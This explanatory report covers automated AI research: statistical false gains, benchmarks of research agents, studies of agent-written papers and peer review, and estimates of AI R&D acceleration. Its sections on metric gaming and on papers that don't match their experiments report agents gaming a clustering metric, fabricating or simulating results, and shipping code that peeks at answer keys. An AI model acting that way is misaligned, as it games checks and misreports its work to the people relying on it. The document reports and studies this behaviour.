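Suppose an agent trains a model once with the original code and then tries 700 edits, with one run each. None of the edits has any effect, so the 701 scores differ only because of seed noise. The agent keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far. The first edit has to beat one earlier run, which happens half the time. The second has to be the best of three runs, which has a probability of 1/3, and edit number $k$ has to be the best of $k+1$. The expected number of edits that the agent keeps is

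$$\sum_{k=1}^{700}\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{701}\approx \ln 701+0.577-1\approx 6.1$$

The number of false gains doesn't depend on the size of the noise. More precise measurements make the false gains smaller, but there are still about six.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of the 701 runs will look about $3.1s$ better than the baseline:

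| Useless edits tried | Expected number kept | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 $s$ |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5 $s$ |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1 $s$ |

In the NanoGPT speedrun, $s$ was about 0.0013, so 700 useless edits would appear to lower the validation loss by 0.004. Thirty extra training steps lowered it by about the same amount. The false gains come quickly at first and then more slowly, so a graph of the best score looks like real progress that is leveling off.

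In Karpathy's two-day run, about 20 of 700 changes helped. Luck alone would hardly ever produce that many, since the number of false gains has a standard deviation of only about 2.3. The 20 changes together also sped up the training of a larger model, but that test combined them all, so it doesn't show which ones mattered, and a few may have done nothing.

A lucky score also makes real improvements harder to find. If the best score is $3.1s$ too good, an edit that really improves the model by $s$ has about a 2% chance of beating it in a single run.

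New runs solve this problem because they were not used to choose the winner. If the agent trains the winning version eight more times with new seeds, the average will be close to the baseline's true score, with a standard error of $s/\sqrt{8}\approx 0.35s$, and the apparent gain of $3.1s$ disappears. The agent has to leave the original winning run out of the average, because including it would preserve a ninth of the false gain. The speedrun's eight-run acceptance test relies on the same principle.

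Retraining doesn't help if the luck lies in the validation data. Suppose an image classifier is right 80% of the time, and the agent measures this on 1,000 photographs. The standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}}\approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 700 edits changed at random which validation photographs the classifier got right, without changing its true accuracy of 80%, the best version would score about 84%. Real edits leave most answers unchanged, so the inflation is usually smaller. Retraining the best version may give 84% again, because the edit happens to suit those photographs. This is validation overfitting. A hidden test on 1,000 new photographs reveals the error, because the expected accuracy there is 80%. It can do this only once, because if the agent sees the hidden score and tries again, the hidden test becomes a second validation set.

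### Visible and hidden progress

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, measures how much of an agent's visible progress carries over to new data. It has 29 machine learning tasks, and an agent gets 24 hours for each. The agent can submit any number of times and receives a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the system also scores it on hidden data but never shows the agent that score.

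The main measure is the average hidden-test reward over the whole period:

$$\text{AUARC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden-test reward of the agent's best version during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval, and $T$ is the total time. A trivial solution typically gets a reward of 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. An improvement counts for more if the agent finds it early.

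For example, suppose an agent's best version has a validation reward of 0.2 for the first six hours and 0.5 for the other 18. The average over the 24 hours is 0.425. If the first version has the same reward on hidden data but the second version's is only 0.4, the hidden-test average is 0.35. Bespoke Labs divides the difference by the larger of the two averages, which gives a gap of 18%.

A hidden score below the validation score doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden data may be harder. A hidden score that falls while the validation score rises is better evidence. This happened when Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors, although a single drop could also be noise.

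Submitting more often didn't seem to help. Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden-test average (−0.26). Some models also relied much more on tuning than others. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol changed only the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7% for Fable 5.1. Part of this difference may be because Fable 5.1, like Claude Opus 5, sometimes compared several variants on its own data and submitted only the best. This may also limit overfitting to the official validation score, since every submission is another chance to select a lucky result.

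Another experiment suggests that many of the gains came from ideas that can be put into words. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned on each of 22 tasks into one sentence and gave it to a model starting the same task. Opus 5's hidden-test reward rose from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the way to the 0.592 it had reached after a full search. A program that had scored well only by luck would not have produced such a useful hint. The hints could still be specific to each task, so this doesn't show that the ideas would work on other tasks.

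A commercial project shows how much a favorable test can exaggerate a real gain. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's loop to Amazon's book recommendations and ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. One of their two systems picked six books for each customer and was scored on how often the customer's next purchase was among them. Engineers had reached 3.79% by hand. The agents' best model reached 6.90%, 1.82 times as much.

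The team then tested this model on purchases from 11 different dates. It scored 6.90% on the best date and averaged 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the engineers' result. The improvement is real, but the average gain over the engineers' result is almost a quarter smaller than the gain on the best date. The best of 11 dates would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, but this one was 2.6 above, so the agents may have tuned the model to that date as well as benefiting from luck.

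### High scores for the wrong thing

A hidden test only shows whether a score holds up on new data. It doesn't show whether a high score is worth having. Chandran and colleagues' second system sorted books into groups, then divided each group into smaller ones. Its main score was a weighted average of how similar the books in a group were, at three levels:

$$0.5\,L_1+0.3\,L_2+0.2\,L_3$$

The agent raised this score by creating many more groups, since the books in a small group tend to be more alike. The lower levels ended up full of single-book groups, which are useless to someone browsing. Locking the scoring program so that the agent couldn't edit it didn't prevent this metric gaming.

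The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. None of the 15 runs that followed met all three targets, which covered similarity, genre consistency and group size. After more than 150 experiments, the team concluded that the targets conflicted, a possibility the agent had never raised, and designed a separate step to adjust the groups after training.

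Agents sometimes do work that their metric doesn't reward. In the recommendation system, the engineers' model had left out the 83% of books with no record of being bought together with another book. The agent noticed this during an unrelated experiment and added a way to place those books using their text alone. Nobody had asked it to, and wider coverage can lower the score. But its instructions contained statistics that showed the gap, and Chandran and colleagues think that without them, the agent would have kept optimizing for the other 17%.

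Several other failures wasted experiments without inflating the score. In one run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program timed out. An agent also tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it had been told that this caused overfitting. Repeating failed experiments can also create false gains, because each repeat gives a bad setting another chance to score well by luck.

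### Papers that don't match their experiments

Readers of a paper written by an AI agent have to trust that its numbers came from the experiments it describes. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* checked this in 117 papers by three agents, which each chose their own ideas within 13 areas of computer science. One automated reviewer read only the papers. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and two of the study's human authors inspected each paper.

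| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings don't match the code and logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Score from the paper alone (out of 10) | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |

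Kimi Code sometimes invented results, or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. It planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often ran only a small pilot study. Accurate reporting therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper provides much evidence. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the code and logs. The change of reviewer may explain some of this drop, since the study had no human papers reviewed in the same way. The paper-only reviewer did poorly when the study tested it on human papers. It would have accepted 76% of those that a leading conference had accepted, but also 52% of those the conference had rejected.

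Codex's papers got no better when it repeated eight of the topics on much faster hardware. The models date from early 2026 and newer ones may be more careful, but misreporting was common in other tests as well. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) cites an analysis in which coding agents produced made-up or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases. In the examples the analysis traced, the experiment had failed and the agent had covered this up with simulated output. The paper also cites a benchmark on which even the best models found fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

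Some failures can't be found by checking a paper for false statements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents' complete records on 100 research tasks, lists stopping too early and searching too narrowly as failures, although tight budgets may explain some of these cases. If an agent runs three weak experiments when it had time for thirty, its paper can report all three correctly, and a reader will not know that the agent could have run more.

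### Can agents check one another?

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test of agents as reviewers. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

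Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes several encouraging habits. About a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly withdrew or revised a claim before the study came out, making 32 such corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were evidently willing to publish negative results. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. When agents recalculated the main findings of some studies from these files, every claim they tested held up.

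A ledger of this kind can catch an invented number, but not a number that correctly reports a faulty experiment. One laboratory's agents founded a journal. While the usual reviewers were unavailable, its agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, a prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

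The journal's ordinary reviewers, who read only the text, noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no evidence that a flaw remained. In another test, all 21 text-only setups failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

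Running the code made criticism much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases and minor ones in 24 of 120. Nobody could have known from the text alone which major criticisms would do so. Agents that use the same model also share blind spots, so adding more of them as reviewers may not catch more errors.

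Agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, although a study with too little data can miss a real one. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, the numbers in a graph may all have been accurate, but the agents had plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

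### Judging what a result is worth

A correct result can still be unimportant. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers from leading conferences. Maier reports that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies included a fix that beat the strongest existing method. The comparison exaggerates the difference because conferences had selected the human papers partly for novelty, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in this way.

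A second comparison set the agents' papers against unfiltered human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated 202 pairs of papers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had written them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigor and for claims that fit the evidence, and 0.4 points lower for novelty. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The Gemini models read only the text, which the same study had found to be an unreliable way of judging papers.

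*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can decide which AI safety research proposals deserve funding. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five.

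The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. For the 77% estimate, a different person scored each proposal in a pair, which makes agreement harder. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Choosing the best model also raises the same problem as the 700 edits did. If ten models all guessed at random, the best would score about 58% on average, so a score of 60% is weak evidence of any ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Skill at those tests may not carry over to judging proposals, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

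The benchmark may also underestimate what models could do with more time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. They suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

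### The load on publishing

Agents can now write papers faster than people can check them. In September 2026, arXiv, the main server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv's policy had relied on a limit to how many papers one person could write, which AI tools have removed.

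Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month in all subjects, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Rejected papers count toward the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, and doubling every two years requires growth of only about 3% a month. The limit therefore didn't visibly slow growth in its first month, though submissions might have risen faster without it.

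Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have. A researcher with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days, and a monthly limit treats that person's third good paper the same as someone else's tenth bad one. A limit on quantity is a crude substitute for checking quality. The obvious alternative, automated review, is cheap if it covers only the text. The agents' journal paid $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, and at that price, reviewing every September submission to arXiv would have cost about $1,500. But reviews that raise objections to corrected papers almost as often as to faulty ones would not help moderators much. Reviewers would have to run the code, which requires authors to supply it and someone to pay for the computing.

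### What reliable checks cost

Repeating experiments takes fairly little computing if the agent does it selectively. In the example of 700 useless edits, suppose the agent has measured the baseline precisely. It retests only edits that beat the baseline by at least $2s$, with eight new runs each, and accepts an edit if the average of those runs is more than 3.09 standard errors better than the baseline. About 16 edits will get a retest by luck. This adds around 130 runs, or 18% more computing, and leaves less than a 2% chance that at least one useless edit passes.

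The bigger problem is missed improvements. An edit that really improves the score by $3s$ has an 84% chance of passing both steps, but one that improves it by $s$ has only a 6% chance. An agent trying to combine many small gains needs a lower threshold for the first step and many more runs.

A hidden test uses data that could have gone into training or validation, and it has to be large enough to detect the gain being tested. The test of 1,000 photographs can't confirm a one-point gain, because its standard error is 1.3 points. Halving that error takes four times as many photographs.

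Whether to check code before running it depends mainly on how much time and money a failed run would waste. Experiments on Chandran and colleagues' recommendation system took 9 to 19 hours and cost about 760 times as much as those on their system for grouping books. The team therefore had a second agent review and repair each of the recommendation system's training scripts before running it. In its first review, this agent fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours. For the cheaper system, the team let experiments fail and then restored the previous version.

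A third agent suggested a new direction whenever the best score had improved by less than 8% over five experiments. The best score was 4.17% with the research agent alone, 5.48% after the team added the code reviewer and 6.90% with all three agents. But each stage built on the previous stage's discoveries, so the extra agents may not account for all of the improvement. The team also kept a record of findings that carried over between runs. The repeated tests of 100 epochs show that an agent may ignore such a record, so it is safer to use ordinary code to block experiments that have already failed.

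Better records make results modestly easier to reproduce. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gave agents either a paper with its code or a structured version of the research written for agents. On the hardest items, agents succeeded 54.5% of the time with the structured version and 46.0% with the ordinary one. Agents still invented results for one of the 15 papers when given the structured version and for two when given the ordinary one. Woo and colleagues added a program that checks for fake data and hard-coded results and sends the agent back to fix them. Their full system, which also keeps a permanent record of evidence and failures, scored 5.05 out of 10 on ten research tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while two other systems scored 4.42 and 3.88. Language models assigned these scores, and results varied considerably between tasks.

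Having someone else rebuild an experiment takes more resources than any other check, but it can catch errors that repeated runs miss. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) set up a population of about 10,000 agents in which laboratories compete for computing power and can win funding by proposing to test someone else's claim. One laboratory found a small benefit from training a small language model first and then enlarging it. A second laboratory rebuilt the experiment and included the small model's training in the computing total. It found a benefit more than twice as large, with the enlarged model reaching the same quality using about 30% less computing.

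Seed noise couldn't explain that advantage. The second laboratory trained each version with three seeds, and the scores of the models it trained from scratch varied between seeds by only about a hundredth of the gain. But its baseline was very different from the first laboratory's because it had reassembled the training text. Several other laboratories tested the claim independently, and their results did not all agree. The project's leader has asked for new proposals to settle the disagreement.

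## How much does automation speed up AI research?

Checking results takes people, agents and computing power, so a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments doesn't necessarily improve its models ten times as fast. Lines of code, experiments and hours of agent work measure activity, as do most of the figures that AI companies publish. It is harder to measure whether agents lead to better models sooner, because companies have also hired people and bought chips while adopting agents, and any of these changes could speed up research.

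### The bottleneck formula

Suppose agents make a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes $(1-f)+f/s$ years, so the whole project is faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Automating part of a research project speeds up the whole project by less than it speeds up that part, because the remaining work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the tasks that take up 90% of a one-year project run ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, which makes it about 5.3 times faster.

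| Share of the work that agents speed up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 90% example, the tenth of the work that agents can't speed up ends up taking more than half of the time.

Computing power may be part of that slow remainder. A training run that needs 1,000 GPU-hours will take that long whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and agents can start more runs only if chips are available. In August 2026, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the computing power for experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Agents can ease this limit by choosing experiments better. In TasteVal, Claude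 Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half of their computing time.

The need for human judgment may also limit the speedup. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that code review became a bottleneck as employees produced more code with Claude, and that employees had more ideas and prototypes than the company could pursue. Agents can also add to the checking. Owen and Bye had to examine every result in InnovationEval themselves because the agents' write-ups were misleading.

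The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they also do more of the work that automation makes easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so counting it as four years saved would overstate how much automation sped up the company's research.

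### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use now used more than $600 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a human workday, because an agent can write a program in minutes but can also spend hours waiting for a training run or repeating a mistake. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power also grew substantially over that period. Lower demand for help with broken experiments is better evidence of time saved. Posts in one of the main internal help channels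 declined, and one team stopped holding office hours.

OpenAI bases its claim to have an "automated research intern" on its own measurements, which also show that people often had to step in during longer tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, a step beyond the intern, by March 2028.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

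The bottleneck formula helps explain why. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, points out that a strict bottleneck in other work would also limit how much code people produce. If coding had taken half of engineers' time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only have doubled output. For an eightfold increase, coding would have to have taken at least seven eighths of their time. More probably, engineers now write more code for each unit of progress.

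Anthropic is similarly cautious about Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup on the company's training-code test. The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another or with people.

Anthropic also tested models' judgment on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with what the researcher actually did. It judged the proposal better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview.

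Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so it also tested 127 moments when the researcher chose well. In those, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons against bad choices and 20% of those against good ones, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their choices were bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models improved than that they choose better than researchers.

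People's estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research employees estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up, but that the trial method has become unreliable. Developers in a trial have to do some tasks without AI, so they have a reason to hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. METR (2026) also gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to its questions.

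### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improve instead of how much work people and agents do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

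METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Calculating these ratios also means treating a point near the top of the index as the same amount of progress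 as a point lower down.

Much of the acceleration is not visible to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. Only the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule this out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

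Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but not why. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily settle the matter.

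Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same risk report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

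Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. To meet it, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

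### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR estimated the expenditure horizon of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. This is the budget below which an agent achieves more than people would for the same money, and above which people achieve more. It can help show whether a company would have done better to spend its money on people, which an index of finished models can't show.

METR assumes that people spend $2,500 for each 1% they gain, so Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a gain of about 1.3%. With $10,000, people would have gained 4%, while Opus 4.8 ended at about 1.5%.

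Spending $3,300 on the agent three times fails, and METR explains why by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them clean quickly, leaving nothing for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

The horizon overstates how much money the agent saves. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and another 0.32% for the next $2,800. Its horizon is $3,300, but it would be better to stop the agent at $500 and then hire people. The first 1% would have cost $2,500 in human labor, so the agent saves $2,000.

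Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of what people achieve. Two leading contributors told METR that they spent about 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. They said most of that time went into ideas that failed. A language model that saw only the code, discussions and logs underestimated the hours by 37%. Neither estimate includes the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

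METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, and concludes that agents working alone had contributed very little. Its later finding about Anthropic is consistent with this because it concerns newer models directed by people. METR thinks a person with an agent could outperform either alone, but it has not measured that combination. If an agent's returns no longer fell faster than people's, the two curves would not cross and the horizon would lose its meaning. METR notes that by many definitions, AI research would be automated once this was true throughout frontier development.

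### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the effects of several causes multiply to double the pace, a cause with an 80% share contributes a factor of $2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's assessment.

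Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more chips, so the company has a reason to buy them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power for research. If both double, the pace doubles, and computing power accounts for 45% of the acceleration. Suppose other causes still account for a fifth of the total, as in METR's guess. AI labor's share is then 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%.

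AI may still be the reason the company bought the extra chips. The distinction matters for predicting what would happen if chips ran short or a government limited their use in research. With $C$ fixed, AI would have to multiply labor by about 3.5 to double the pace.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026, they changed how they forecast an earlier milestone, the automation of coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had been extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, but no one knew what length would amount to full automation. They now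 preferred to extrapolate the speedup that AI gives programmers, minus 1. If that quantity doubles at regular intervals, a speedup of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

On November 10, all of the update's authors forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. The group used several methods:

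| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in their full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

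The methods agree fairly well, but they use overlapping data, much of it about one company. The February date is the least secure. Even in the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the probability of so much acceleration by November was less than 4%, so the date comes from simulations that were unlikely under the model. The date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May. The group published quickly and warns that there may be errors.

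According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark made a similar forecast in May, before METR's assessment, giving a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Observers were divided before these results. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some workshop participants see the growing use of AI in research as a step toward full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, said the companies were joining a "hype train" after Anthropic published its June figures.

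A slowdown is possible even if those figures are right. Agents may keep getting better at well-specified work but still need people to choose the questions, as they did poorly without that help in the shadow evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that more data and computing power may not produce a great researcher's judgment, though it considers a stall unlikely. Checking may also limit progress if agents produce results faster than anyone can verify them.

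Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now considers it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace is evidence against the claim that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speedup, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, and extra labor on small experiments would not find them.

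The arithmetic shows why a doubling can't decide the question. Suppose extra labor speeds up 70% of research, while the other 30% always waits for chips or human judgment. The bottleneck formula then gives these speedups, compared with Greenblatt's formula at constant computing power:

| Increase in research labor | Bottleneck formula, $f = 0.7$ | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
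| 10 times | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 44.7 |

Both formulas fit a doubling exactly, just as scaling laws with and without a floor can fit the same small runs. They predict different rates of progress if research labor grows much further and computing power does not. The people who expect bottlenecks are right if progress levels off near three times the old rate, and wrong, at least about the next few years, if it passes five times that rate and keeps rising.

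A tenfold increase in labor wouldn't be enough to tell, because 2.7 and 3.5 are closer together than the ends of METR's current confidence interval, but a hundredfold increase would make the difference obvious. In practice, computing power won't stay constant, so anyone applying this test would need to know how much was used for research, how much work the agents did, and how the unreleased models scored. Anthropic gave METR much of this information and then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most important.
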